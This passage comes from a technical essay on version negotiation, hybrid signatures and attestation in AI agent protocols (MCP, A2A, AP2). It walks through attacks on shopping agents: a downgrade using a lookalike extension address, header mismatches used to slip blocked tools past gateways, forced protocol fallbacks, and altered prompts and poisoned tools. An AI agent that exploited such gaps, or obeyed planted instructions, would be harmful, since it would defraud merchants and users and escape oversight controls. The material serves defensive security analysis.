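3. Issuers create new keys, and merchants obtain the public halves through a channel that does not depend on Ed25519.
4. Merchants install the new software and start accepting version 2.
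5. Each merchant stops accepting version 1.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. If issuers announced their new keys in messages signed only with Ed25519, an attacker who could forge those signatures could announce keys of his own.

A menu that already included ML-DSA would eliminate the first step and, if developers had built and tested the option, most of the second and fourth. A menu containing only RSA, P-256 and Ed25519 would provide no lasting protection, since a quantum computer could break all three. It might not provide temporary protection either, because a merchant can't tell from the public statements which of them to remove.

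Supporters of fixed versions can prepare in the same way by publishing version 2 and installing it everywhere before anyone needs it. The merchant then maintains two suites instead of one, still far fewer than 625 combinations. Housley's advice to have a second algorithm in place therefore works with either design. The Cryptography Incident Review Group similarly recommended systems that let people replace individual schemes quickly, and wanted standards bodies to approve more schemes based on different mathematics.

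Even with a good format, organisations still have to do most of the work. OpenAI and Anthropic know the weaknesses, yet they don't expect to finish migrating their own systems until the first half of 2027, though they expect to finish critical systems sooner. They had previously planned to take several years. Official timetables have changed too. NIST published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030. Soghoian writes that by 3 December NIST was already promising a faster schedule.

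### Two signatures, both required

A designer who distrusts both old and new algorithms can put two signatures on one object and require both. The Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages these combinations, called hybrids, when the schemes rely on different mathematics. How this would work for an oversight format is inferred from how signatures work.

Suppose a mandate carries an Ed25519 signature and an ML-DSA signature over the same text, made with separate keys. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the effort needed to forge each one. The merchant's rule determines the effort needed to forge the mandate:

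- if both signatures must pass, at least max(*s*₁, *s*₂);
- if either one is enough, only min(*s*₁, *s*₂).

Under the first rule, an attacker who breaks Ed25519 still has to forge the ML-DSA signature, so the merchant can keep selling while the designers prepare a replacement.

Under the second rule, the attacker writes a false mandate, forges the Ed25519 signature and leaves out the other signature. The merchant accepts the mandate, just as a merchant who still took version 1 would. The extra signature can even weaken security. If a cautious issuer had added HAWK to a sound older scheme in early 2026, a merchant who accepted either signature would have become vulnerable to any attack on HAWK.

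A rule to "check both if both are present" also fails because the attacker decides which signatures are present. The JWS standard allows several signatures on one payload and leaves each application to decide which must pass. A merchant should therefore record in its own table of keys that an issuer always provides both signatures, and reject any mandate from that issuer with only one.

This also allows a gradual upgrade. An issuer can start adding the second signature while older merchants continue to check only the first, provided their software tolerates the addition. Merchants that have updated then require both signatures from that issuer. The older merchants get no benefit until they update, but they don't lose any sales.

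Both signatures should also cover a label marking the document as requiring both. Otherwise, an attacker who could forge only ML-DSA might take an old mandate with a genuine Ed25519 signature, add a forged ML-DSA signature and present it as a new mandate. The old Ed25519 signature would not match a text that includes the label.

Two signatures protect against separate failures only if they don't share a weakness. If the mandate identifies a shopping basket by its SHA-256 hash, someone who finds two baskets with the same hash can swap them without changing either signature. An attacker who breaks into a machine holding both private keys can sign anything with them.

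An Ed25519 signature (64 bytes) paired with the smallest ML-DSA signature (2,420 bytes) takes 2,484 bytes. But if Ed25519 is already weak, the pair's security depends almost entirely on ML-DSA. A more cautious designer could combine ML-DSA with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions. McGrew thought hash-based signatures offered the best protection against future advances in cryptanalysis. A compact version of SLH-DSA has signatures of 7,856 bytes, which brings the pair to 10,276 bytes, or about 13,700 characters once encoded for a JSON token. That size is acceptable for an agent card that clients download occasionally, but harder to justify for every entry in a long audit log.

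## How agent protocols choose a version

Two sound signatures on a mandate protect a merchant only if both sides use the version that requires them. A shopping agent may have to settle on a protocol version three times in one purchase. It might search a catalogue through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect models to tools. It might then talk to the merchant's agent over Agent2Agent (A2A) and pay with mandates under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Each protocol has its own method for choosing a version, and the choice of AP2 version depends on messages sent over A2A.

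### MCP puts the version on every request

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses dates as version numbers. Until July 2026, a client opened each session with a request named "initialize", and the version agreed there applied to the whole session. The 28 July 2026 revision removed this handshake. Every request now carries a version number, and the server accepts or refuses each request separately, according to MCP's *Versioning and Compatibility*. MCP's designers call revisions from July 2026 onwards "modern", earlier ones "legacy", and software that supports both "dual-era".

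A server that doesn't support the requested version must return an error listing the versions it does support. In the specification's example, a client requests version 1900-01-01 and the server lists 2026-07-28 and 2025-11-25. The client should then retry with a version both support, which need not be the newest.

Over HTTP, a request carries the version in its body and in a header, which a gateway can read without parsing the body. Other headers repeat the request's method and tool name. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to refuse any request whose headers and body don't match.

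Suppose a company's gateway reads only the headers, allows a tool named "get_weather" and blocks one named "execute_sql". An agent could put "get_weather" in the header and "execute_sql" in the body. The gateway would let the request through, but a server following the July rules would reject it because the names don't match. A server following the older rules isn't required to compare them and might run the database command.

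Gateways that enforce policy from these headers should therefore refuse requests with an older version number or none, which in effect sets a minimum version. This is only a recommendation, and following it means turning away every older client. To keep serving those clients, a gateway has to read the request body.

MCP introduced the version header in June 2025. If a request lacks the header, a server that still supports older clients may treat the request as version 2025-03-26, and any other server must refuse it.

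### When an MCP client falls back

A dual-era client sends a modern request first. If the server replies with HTTP 400, "Bad Request", the client should read the body of the reply. If the body contains a recognised modern error, the server is modern, so the client corrects its request or picks another version from the server's list. If the body is empty or unfamiliar, the client falls back to "initialize" and the older revision. It may fall back further, to a connection method from November 2024.

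Treating every unfamiliar reply as a sign of age has a practical justification. Developers wrote the old servers before anyone had defined the modern errors, so nobody can list all the ways in which those servers fail. Some never answer an unfamiliar first request, and some built with MCP's official Rust library simply exit. Both examples come from Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide to its TypeScript library. The library can reach a server over HTTP or run it as a local program, and in its automatic mode it responds to failures like this:

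| Result of the first modern request | Server reached over HTTP | Server run as a local program |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised modern error | Stays modern | Stays modern |
| Unrecognised "Bad Request" reply | Falls back | Not applicable |
| Login refused (401 or 403) | Stops with an error | Not applicable |
| Server failure (500 and above) | Stops with an error | Not applicable |
| No answer in time | Stops with an error | Falls back |
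| Connection closes or program exits | Stops with an error | Falls back |
| Browser blocks the request under its cross-site rules | Falls back | Not applicable |

Over HTTP, the TypeScript library generally falls back only after it receives a reply, which makes it stricter than the browsers that POODLE exploited. The following account of who could deliberately cause a fallback is inferred from these rules.

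TLS prevents a network attacker from forging a reply. The attacker can still cut or delay the connection, but over HTTP that normally produces an error rather than a fallback. Anyone who controls a machine where the TLS connection ends, such as a load balancer or a company gateway that decrypts traffic, can trigger the fallback by replacing the server's reply with an empty "Bad Request". A gateway could also do this by accident if it rejects headers it doesn't recognise, and every dual-era client behind it would then use the older revision without anyone noticing.

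The server itself can always falsely claim to support only an old version of the protocol. A malicious server gains little from this, since the client would have sent it the request anyway.

Clients that run inside a web page may be more exposed. Browsers give scripts much the same error for a broken connection as for a request blocked by cross-site rules. If the library can't tell the two apart, an attacker could force a fallback by blocking the first attempt and allowing the second, much as in POODLE. Testing the library would show whether this works.

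Local programs don't use TLS at all, and a heavily loaded computer might delay one long enough to trigger a fallback.

A single fallback can also have lasting effects, because clients should remember whether a server is modern or legacy and may keep that record across restarts. The TypeScript guide warns that an outdated "legacy" record "succeeds silently against an upgraded server". The server is also unlikely to detect the error. A dual-era server that receives "initialize" serves the older revision, and MCP's versioning rules include no equivalent of the signal that browsers sent to TLS servers when they retried.

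### What the older revision lacks

The July revision also tightened MCP's rules on logging in, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). To use a tool, a client often gets permission from a separate authorisation server, which sends back a short-lived code. The server should now identify itself when it sends the code, and the client must check any identification it receives before using the code. This helps a client that uses several authorisation servers avoid sending one server's code to another. Clients must also record which server issued each stored credential and never use it with a different one.

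A fallback doesn't necessarily remove these login protections. In the TypeScript library, they apply to both old and new revisions once a developer enables them, so a fallback mainly removes the header comparison. Software that ties the checks to the protocol version would lose more protections. The November 2024 revision is weaker still, because MCP only added OAuth, a common standard for granting access, in March 2025, as Zheng and Zhang note.

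The July revision also added a field in which each side lists the optional extensions it supports. If only one side supports an extension, that side must either continue without it or refuse the request. An extension that limits an agent's spending should require refusal, or the other side could avoid the limit by not listing the extension.

Programs often use an older version without anyone forcing a fallback. By default, the TypeScript library uses the 2025 handshake and never tries the July revision. To use the July revision, developers have to choose the automatic mode or pin that version, which makes the client refuse anything older. Two up-to-date programs with the default client settings will therefore use the older revision even if both could use the newer one. This is not a downgrade under Bhargavan and colleagues' definition, because the parties' configurations select the older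 revision.

### A2A treats a missing version as 0.3

A2A 1.0 also puts the version in a header on every request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide, a request without this header counts as version 0.3, not the latest version. Clix, whose service accepts A2A requests, documents the same rule for its own servers.

The rule doesn't require agents to accept version 0.3. An agent that supports only 1.0 returns an error when a 0.3 client contacts it. To serve both versions with the Python library described in *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a developer must list both on the agent's card and turn on a compatibility setting. ADK-Rust's *adk-server 0.8.4*, a library for building agents in Rust, is more permissive and includes both in its fixed list of supported versions.

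If an agent accepts both 1.0 and 0.3 and defaults to 0.3 when the version header is missing, an intermediary that drops unfamiliar headers would make it treat a 1.0 request as a 0.3 request. This would probably cause an error rather than a silent downgrade, because the two versions use different method names and data structures. An attacker who wanted a downgrade would also have to rewrite the body.

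An agent that prefers the older rules can leave out the header and use the old method names, and it will look like an honest agent that hasn't upgraded.

Treating a missing header as 0.3 will also do more harm if attackers find a weakness in that version. The harm seems small at present, because the main differences Clix lists are method names, data structures and the way long results are split into pages, none of which is a security protection. But if a missing header still means 0.3 when version 2.0 arrives, the default will be two generations old.

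Treating a missing header as the latest version would be worse for old clients, because each new release would change the meaning of their existing requests. Requiring the header would avoid both problems but would reject any 0.3 client that doesn't send it.

A client reads an agent's card to learn which versions the agent supports. Signing the card is still optional in version 1.0.0 (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026, *A2ABREAK*), so a client can't treat a missing signature as evidence of tampering.

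This leaves room for a downgrade during discovery, though the following example is an inference. Suppose an agent supports versions 1.0 and 0.3, and an attacker breaks into a directory that stores copies of its card and removes the signature and the entry for 1.0. A client that reads the altered card uses 0.3 and has no sign that anything is wrong. TLS doesn't help, because the card was altered before the directory sent it. Requiring a signature would help if the client already knew which key to expect, but not if the card could supply its own key, a flaw familiar from JSON Web Tokens.

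### The AP2 downgrade

AP2 can run on top of A2A as an extension. The merchant's agent card includes a web address that identifies the AP2 extension, and the shopping agent looks for this address before it starts a purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) showed how an attacker could exploit this step to downgrade a purchase from AP2 version 0.2 to 0.1.

Their August 2026 analysis catalogued 48 threats to AP2 across five ways of arranging the agents and tools. To score each threat, they averaged a conventional severity rating with a rating for features of AI agents, such as autonomy and tool use:

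score = (severity + agent features) / 2 × 0.97

Both ratings run from 0 to 10. The factor of 0.97 lowers the score slightly because the attacks had been demonstrated but had not appeared in real systems. For example, planting misleading text in a product catalogue scored (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, which falls in the high range (7.0 to 8.9).

Eight threats reached that band in at least one arrangement. One was the downgrade. The other seven were unrelated to protocol versions and included tools with confusingly similar names and a payment service that mixed up different merchants' data. Eight independent experts rated a sample of 25 threats, and their ratings led to the original band in 111 of 120 cases. This agreement shows that the scoring is repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the scores predict which attacks will happen.

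The downgrade works like this:

1. A shopping agent looks for a merchant, and an attacker on the discovery path answers first with an unverified card.
2. The card contains an extension address that differs from the genuine one by a single character, with the digit "1" in place of the letter "l".
3. The shopping agent compares addresses loosely and accepts the false one.
4. The attacker's endpoint supports only AP2 version 0.1, so the purchase continues under that version.
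5. The user's mandate gets a valid signature, and every later signature check passes.

Other researchers had found that an attacker could reuse a version 0.1 mandate or attach it to a different transaction. Version 0.2 added defences against both attacks, and the downgrade removes those defences. A mandate for a $50 camera might then authorise a second $50 payment without any forgery. The signatures remain valid because they cover the mandate but not the discovery step that determined its version. In TLS 1.3, the server's signature also covers the negotiation.

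In Aviv and colleagues' fix, the shopping agent compares the address, character by character, with a genuine one it already holds, or checks it against a signed card. If the address doesn't match, the agent fails closed, meaning it abandons the purchase instead of trying an older version.

The exact match can't establish who is at the other end, because the genuine address is public and an attacker who can write a false card can copy it. So the shopping agent must also refuse if an endpoint that advertises version 0.2 starts using version 0.1, and it needs a signed card to know that it has reached the right merchant. The companies that check the mandate could stop the attack independently by rejecting versions older than 0.2. These last points are inferences from the attack, and Aviv and colleagues' own repair applies only to the shopping agent.

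No complete public AP2 system existed at the time, so the researchers built their own. Their demonstration shows that the attack works on an agent with loose matching, but not that any company has deployed such an agent. The flaw is at least easy to find. Aviv and colleagues ran their security scanner five times on a system with several cooperating agents. Its check of source code and settings found the flaw every time, and the part that used a language model to try attacks found it twice.

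### What broader security studies tested

Three other studies from 2026 examined agent protocols more broadly: Zheng and Zhang's *AgentRFC*, Lotfi and colleagues' study of A2A, and Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues' *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*.

| Study | Protocols | Method | Findings about versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anbiaee and colleagues, February | MCP, A2A, Agora, ANP | Judged the likelihood and impact of 12 risks | One of the 12 risks |
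| Zheng and Zhang, March | MCP, A2A and three others | Checked formal models against 11 principles, then tested software | None |
| Lotfi and colleagues, September | A2A 1.0.0 | Built a formal model from the specification and searched it for gaps | None |

Anbiaee and colleagues identified the risk that a protocol lacks protection against returning to a vulnerable version. They scored this risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, each rated from 1 to 3. In their judgement, MCP had no version pinning, while ANP, a protocol for open networks of agents, offered "version hints" that software could ignore. They thought a downgrade in A2A would do limited damage because its login system would contain it. They based these ratings on the protocols' designs, not on attacks or incidents, and they rated MCP before its July revision. The MCP rating also concerns old releases of server software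 more than the version that two programs negotiate. Their experiment tested a different risk, in which two MCP servers offer tools with the same name and the client calls the wrong one.

Agora, the fourth protocol, lets agents write and share documents that define how they will communicate. A hash identifies exactly which document the agents are using, but it doesn't show whether someone has published a safer one, and agents may keep accepting the hashes of old documents.

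Zheng and Zhang turned the rules of each of five protocols into a small model, typically with two or three agents, and had a program explore every state the model could reach. They checked the protocols against 11 security principles, 55 combinations in all, and found 33 violations in the specifications. They then ran 42 tests on real software to see whether problems found in the models also occurred there. They also modelled five ways of connecting protocols, and 20 of 21 safety checks failed. They are still reporting some of these problems to developers and have not published full details.

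Many of the violations are gaps by Zheng and Zhang's own standard and don't break any rule in the protocol. None of their 11 principles concerns the choice of version. The closest is that a protocol in an unclear state should choose the most restrictive behaviour. MCP's fallback after an unfamiliar reply and A2A's treatment of a missing header on servers that accept 0.3 would both fail this principle if it were applied to version choice. Zheng and Zhang did not make this comparison.

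Lotfi and colleagues used language models to extract 929 statements from the A2A specification. They reduced the 283 statements that described states or changes of state to a model with 37 states and 76 transitions. They then searched for attacks by someone who follows every rule in the specification.

The search produced 17 candidates. An automated check rejected one, and human reviewers removed a duplicate and four false alarms, leaving 11 real gaps. Precision was 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. The combined accuracy score of 84.6% assumes that the automated check missed nothing among the candidates. The score doesn't measure how many gaps in A2A the search failed to find.

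One of the 11 gaps lets a client join another client's conversation if it knows the conversation's identifier. Another lets an agent advertise skills it doesn't have. A third means the user can't see which agent in a chain has asked for a password or other credential. None of the 11 concerns the choice of version, but the study was unlikely to find such a gap because Lotfi and colleagues modelled a single version and assumed that everyone used every optional safeguard, including signed cards. Many downgrades depend on a missing safeguard or on a second, weaker version.

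Aviv and colleagues' downgrade is therefore the only attack on version choice demonstrated in these four studies. This doesn't show that such attacks are rare, because two of the other three studies didn't look for them and the third only estimated the risk.

### The case for accepting old versions

Old clients often can't adapt. A legacy MCP client that meets a modern-only server can't move up to the newer revision, so the connection fails. The server can at best list its supported versions in the error message, which helps only if the user sees it and knows what to do. For A2A, the Agentic AI Foundation tells developers to fix such failures on the server by adding support for version 0.3. The owner of an old client may have no access to its code, or may depend on a supplier that has gone out of business.

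New versions also need to work with old ones to spread. Zheng and Zhang put downloads of MCP's software libraries at more than 97 million a month. On the day the July revision came out, almost every MCP server in use was a legacy server, so a client that refused them would have had little to connect to, and developers would have had little reason to install it.

The TypeScript library's cautious default similarly lets developers install the new library without changing how their programs communicate, then move to the July revision when they are ready. If the update broke existing connections, some developers would put it off and miss other security fixes.

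Strictness can even weaken oversight. If a company's gateway refuses an old but useful tool, employees may connect their agents to the tool directly, where the gateway can't log or block anything. This is a guess, but there is a precedent in how browser makers worked around faulty TLS servers.

All these arguments are strongest when a client first contacts a server and doesn't know which versions it supports. They are much weaker once the client has used a newer version with that server, because a sudden return to the old one is suspicious. MCP clients already remember which kind of server they are dealing with, but may test again if a later request fails. A stricter client could refuse to go back to the older version unless a person approves, including in the occasional case where a server has returned to older software for good reasons.

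The right default also depends on what the agent is doing. Using an old version carries little risk when the agent fetches a weather forecast, but more when it makes a payment. With MCP's TypeScript library, a developer can use the automatic mode for the forecast tool and pin the July revision for the payment tool. If the payment tool's server doesn't support that revision, the payment fails, and the agent has to find another way to pay or ask its user for help.

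## Attestation of the model and machine behind an agent

A shopping agent can use the newest version of every protocol and still run on an altered model. A merchant needs attestation to detect this. Attestation evidence identifies exact software, so the values a verifier accepts have to change with every update to the agent, even when the format of the evidence stays the same.

### From measurement to decision

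Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general method, which the IETF published as RFC 9334. The document is informational and defines roles and terms, not a message format. Applied to an agent, the method has five steps:

1. **Measurement.** A protected part of the machine hashes the software before it starts. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure the agent's software.
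2. **Evidence.** The machine signs these measurements together with a random value that the verifier has just sent, which shows that the signature is new.
3. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature, often relying on the manufacturer to vouch for the key, and compares the measurements with reference values, the known-good values that the software's maker supplies.
4. **Result.** The verifier signs a result, which can be a plain yes or no or a fuller description of the machine.
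5. **Decision.** The relying party, here the merchant, applies its own rules to the result and accepts or refuses the agent.

A relying party assumes that an attester doesn't comply until it receives an acceptable result, so the method fails closed.

The result can reach the merchant in two ways. In the "passport" model, the agent obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to one merchant after another. In the "background-check" model, the merchant forwards the agent's evidence to the verifier without reading it.

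Both models make it easier to change the format of the evidence. A verifier can accept evidence in several formats and issue results in the one format a merchant already reads, so when a chip maker changes its evidence, only verifiers need new software. The format of the results is harder to change because every merchant has to read it. If the result is only a yes or no, the verifier alone chooses the minimum version, so a merchant who wants a stricter minimum needs results that include version numbers.

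### What the evidence proves

Successful attestation shows that a particular machine measured particular software at about a particular time. Its reliability depends on the manufacturer, the measuring code and the secrecy of the signing key. The software can also change immediately after the measurement. Birkholz and colleagues accept that no protocol can rule this out, and aim only to make the evidence recent enough for the party relying on it.

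A hash of a model's weights identifies the model exactly, but it isn't enough to predict what the model will do. The same model can make a sensible purchase after reading one web page and a harmful one after reading a page with planted instructions. Damodaran (2026), in *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity*, warns that if an agent's behaviour has drifted, a valid attestation gives "a false signal" that it is still behaving as before. Evidence of what an agent did has to come from audit records.

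### Tokens and profiles

The standard format for this evidence, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), leaves many choices open. RFC 9711 (Lundblade et al.), which defines the format, allows a token to use either JSON or CBOR, a compact binary format, and doesn't require any particular claim. Two programs can therefore both follow the standard and still be unable to read each other's tokens. The RFC is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track.

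A profile fixes some or all of these choices for one use. For example, *execution receipt eat profile v0.1*, a specification from Ardur, a small project, requires a CBOR token and allows only one signature algorithm, ES256. Each token carries the profile's identifier, which ends in "v1".

A profile that fixes every choice works much like a fixed-suite version. If researchers broke ES256, Ardur would have to publish a "v2" profile. But both profiles would use the same general format, so developers could keep their parser and change only the rules. A looser profile leaves some choices open, and its users have to agree on those some other way.

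The number of profiles can also grow. Ardur has a separate JSON profile for the same receipts, and a verifier that supports ten profiles accepts tokens that use any of them. Each token includes its profile's name, so the verifier should check that name against its own list and reject any it doesn't find, just as it should with a JSON Web Token's algorithm identifier. Profile names also have no built-in order, so software can't safely infer which is newer, and the verifier's owner has to decide when to remove each one.

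### Four drafts from 2026

Between February and June 2026, four authors filed drafts with the IETF that apply attestation to AI agents or models. All four are individual drafts, which are proposals anyone can file, not standards. None has "ietf" in its file name, the label for drafts that a working group has adopted. A draft lapses after six months unless its author replaces it, and three of these first versions were more than six months old by early October.

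*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) defines claims for a model's name, a hash of its weights, its training data and the services it may call. Damodaran's PTV lets an agent prove that its configuration is approved without revealing the configuration. *The Authorization Type Attestation (ATA) Protocol* (Anokhin, 2026) proposes a way to show whether a person's device or an AI provider's server authorised a session. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) links signed records of the training data, the weights, the server and each answer.

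| First version | Version field | Algorithms | Rule for unknown values | Intended IETF status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messous, February | None | Any registered hash function, named beside each hash; no required signature algorithm | None of its own | Informational |
| Sharif, March | "1.0" in most records, none in signatures on answers | Only ECDSA P-256 and SHA-256 | None | Standards track |
| Damodaran, April | "1.0" in every message | No required proof system | None, though extensions can contain anything | Standards track |
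| Anokhin, June | Not yet defined | Some encryption choices; no signature algorithm | None, but missing attestation counts as "UNSIGNED" | Experimental |

Messous puts an algorithm identifier beside each hash so that developers can adopt a new hash function without adding claims or breaking existing parsers. But the draft refers to a public registry instead of listing the permitted functions, so each verifier needs its own allowlist. Sharif, by contrast, fixes the algorithms and leaves post-quantum signatures to later revisions. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit elliptic curves, every signed record in Sharif's design would need a new algorithm.

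PTV can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Both sides need to know which proof system is being used, but Damodaran's version number doesn't identify it. The prototype used Groth16, which took about 187 milliseconds to create a proof and less than 5 to check one. Another developer could choose a different system and also send "1.0", and the two programs couldn't check each other's proofs. None of PTV's seven error codes is for an unsupported version.

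An agent using PTV can send ordinary evidence instead of a proof. A merchant who needs the proof must refuse anything else, because otherwise the agent can choose whichever is easier to provide.

Anokhin plans for the faulty middleboxes that delayed TLS 1.3. ATA first puts its attestation in a TLS extension. If a middlebox blocks that, ATA can send the attestation after the TLS handshake, and if that also fails, the session continues as "UNSIGNED". This helps ATA work on existing networks, but an attacker who can block both methods could force an unsigned session, much as in the POODLE attack. ATA lets each recipient decide whether to accept unsigned sessions, and only recipients that refuse them are safe from this attack. ATA also excludes model versions from its scope, so a provider can replace its model without changing the attestation.

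Messous's profile inherits the general advice that verifiers should ignore claims they don't recognize. But one of its claims lists the services an agent may call, so an older verifier that didn't recognize this claim would ignore the limit.

### Rollback to an old version

The signature on a model or on a machine's firmware (the built-in software that starts the hardware) stays valid after the maker finds a flaw in that version. Someone who controls the machine can reinstall the old version, which is called rollback. The machine then reports the old version accurately, and the verifier has to recognise that it is no longer acceptable.

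Birkholz and colleagues let a verifier check that a measurement equals a reference value, falls within a range or belongs to a set. A range suits version numbers, because "12 or higher" excludes every older release. Hashes don't follow release order, so the verifier needs a list of approved hashes, and someone has to delete those of old releases.

There are three common defences against rollback:

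- **A minimum accepted version.** The verifier's owner can raise it for every machine at once, but the old software still works with other verifiers.
- **A counter that only rises.** The machine stores a number in protected hardware and refuses to start software with a lower one. This works without a verifier, but once the counter has risen, the owner can't return to an earlier release if the new one is faulty.
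- **Revocation.** The maker publishes a list of withdrawn versions. This works for hashes, but a verifier with an outdated list will accept a withdrawn version, so it must fail closed if it can't get a recent one.

Some hardware ties the signing key to the firmware version. On AMD's protected virtual machines, the firmware uses the chip's secrets and a version number to derive the key that signs the evidence, as Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*. Older firmware therefore signs its evidence with a different key, which a verifier can refuse.

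An attacker may also prevent an update instead of reversing one. Birkholz and colleagues describe malware that stops a machine from rebooting so that its owner can't install a fix. Their remedy is a protected timer that forces a reboot unless it keeps receiving fresh results showing that the machine is healthy.

The list of approved hashes needs protection too. An attacker who can change it can approve any model, and one who can replace it with an old signed copy can restore approval for every model on that copy.

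### A model that changes every week

Suppose a company updates the model behind its shopping agents every Monday. Release 41 has the hash *H*₄₁ and release 42 has *H*₄₂. The company needs two days to update all its servers, so the verifier must accept both hashes for a while:

1. On Saturday, the company sends *H*₄₂ to the verifier.
2. On Monday morning, it starts moving servers to release 42.
3. At noon on Wednesday, when the last server has moved, it withdraws *H*₄₁.

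If the company forgets the first step, merchants will start refusing honest agents on Monday. If it forgets the third, nobody will notice, but an attacker can keep using release 41. If it keeps forgetting the third step for a year, the verifier will accept 52 models, and the attacker can choose the weakest.

Withdrawal also takes time to have an effect. Suppose the verifier downloads the list every six hours and its results last 24 hours. It may accept release 41 until 6 p.m. on Wednesday, and a merchant may accept a result issued at that moment until 6 p.m. on Thursday:

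longest delay = time between downloads + lifetime of a result = 6 + 24 = 30 hours

An emergency withdrawal would face the same delay. A merchant could shorten it to six hours by requesting a new attestation for each large purchase. Damodaran similarly recommends letting relying parties in high-stakes uses demand a fresh attestation for each decision.

The company could avoid sending out a new hash every week by signing a statement that release 42 has the hash *H*₄₂. The verifier would check the signature, the hash and whether the release number meets its minimum. The company would only have to announce increases in that minimum, but anyone who stole its signing key could approve any model. Under either arrangement, a matching hash shows that the company approved the release, not that anyone else has tested it, and a merchant's test of release 41 doesn't show how release 42 behaves.

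Sharif's rules for replacing keys would leave a longer gap. Sharif recommends keeping an old key published for 30 days after it is replaced so that people can still check recent answers. If the company made a new key for each weekly release, four or five old keys would be valid at any time. A server still running an old model could sign a new answer with one of them, and the signature would pass. Checking the hash of the weights against known-good versions would catch this, but Sharif makes that check optional.

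### Tests of altered agents

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured how much attestation helps against altered agents. They simulated eight organisations, each with five agents that handled student records, and used two for their security tests. They planned 75 trials for each of 14 attacks, running each of five wordings three times on each of five language models. They added one group of defences at a time, and a panel of five language models decided by majority vote whether each attack had been stopped.

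Before the agent's model ran, the attestation check compared the model, the agent's web-search tool and a hash of the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) with approved versions.

| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
| Altering the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

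Model replacement had succeeded every time because the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the work it was given. The only protection against altered prompts had been the model's occasional refusal to follow them. The improvement for tools is less certain. Nguyen and Husain saw the rates for attacks that no defence targeted move by 10 to 25 points between runs, so the 19-point rise could have been chance. But the check gives a clear reason for the rise, and no poisoned tool got past it.

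The three results of 100% are weaker evidence than 75 trials might suggest, because each trial repeated almost the same comparison. Ordinary code compared the agent with its approved version before the model ran, so neither the wording of the attack nor the choice of model could affect the outcome.

The check also ran in the same process as the agent and compared unsigned values, so anyone who controlled the machine could have falsified them. It identified the tool by the names of its module and function, so it would probably miss a change to the function's code that left those names the same. It ran only when a request first entered the system, so it did not check agents that the request reached later.

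Attestation did little to stop prompt injection through the data an agent reads. The system stopped 51% of these attacks with no defences and 52% with every defence on. The defences added about 174 microseconds to a request, and agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before (92% against 91%).

Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package, which uses Entity Attestation Tokens and works differently from the simulation. An agent's organisation writes the approved model, tools and prompt into the agent's identity token. The computer running the agent signs a report of what it is running now, and the organisation receiving a request compares that report with the token. The test results come from the simulation, not the package. A compromised computer could still sign a false report.

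None of the 14 attacks restored an older approved model or prompt, so the tests don't show how well ATI handles rollback. An organisation that updated its model weekly would have to issue new tokens weekly, and each old token would remain valid for the old model until it expired or someone revoked it. In the simulation, the certificate's signature didn't cover its expiry date, so an attacker who could edit the certificate could set a later date. Nguyen and Husain say a full deployment should sign the expiry date.

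### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

A client that checks attestation over TLS needs to know that the machine described in the evidence is the one at the other end of the connection. The link between the evidence and the connection is called a binding. Cocos AI, a system for running AI on protected hardware, sent the evidence during the TLS handshake and bound it to a temporary key, but not to the connection. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an attacker who extracted that key could relay genuine evidence and make a client trust the wrong machine.

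Extracting the key requires physical access to the server or a sophisticated attack on its hardware. But protected hardware is meant to withstand such attackers, and with a better binding, one stolen key would not be enough. Sardar and colleagues argue that the evidence has to depend on a secret shared only by the two ends of the connection. They modelled seven ways of binding evidence inside the handshake in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, and found all seven insecure. Sardar (2026) reports in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that an earlier professional review of one affected system, made by Meta, hadn't used such methods and missed the weakness.

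The flaw affected Cocos AI from version 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, even though the developers completely redesigned this part of the software in version 0.7.0. When NIST published its entry on 26 March 2026, there was no patch and no complete workaround. Version 0.9.0 instead lets TLS set up the secure channel and exchanges the evidence separately. Cocos AI's developers describe this design in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*.

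Other projects took longer. Sardar and colleagues first told a vendor about the problem on 7 October 2025. A draft IETF specification with the same weakness was withdrawn on 23 July 2026. Another company, Privasys, moved two of its programs to attestation after the handshake on 4 September. Sardar and colleagues recommend that everyone make this change, partly because long sessions need repeated attestation anyway. In their September analysis, the systems from Meta and Edgeless Systems were still vulnerable.

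The repair required the developers to change what the evidence was bound to, which meant changing both the server that produced it and the client that checked it. An algorithm identifier would not have made this easier, because the signatures and hash functions were sound.

The hardware's signature doesn't show which binding a server used. On AMD's system, software inside the virtual machine supplies the binding value, and the firmware signs it without interpreting it. A client therefore has to know in advance which binding to expect. A client that tried the new binding first and then accepted the old one would let an attacker force the fallback, as browsers did in the POODLE attack.

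## Stored records, new fields and changed meanings

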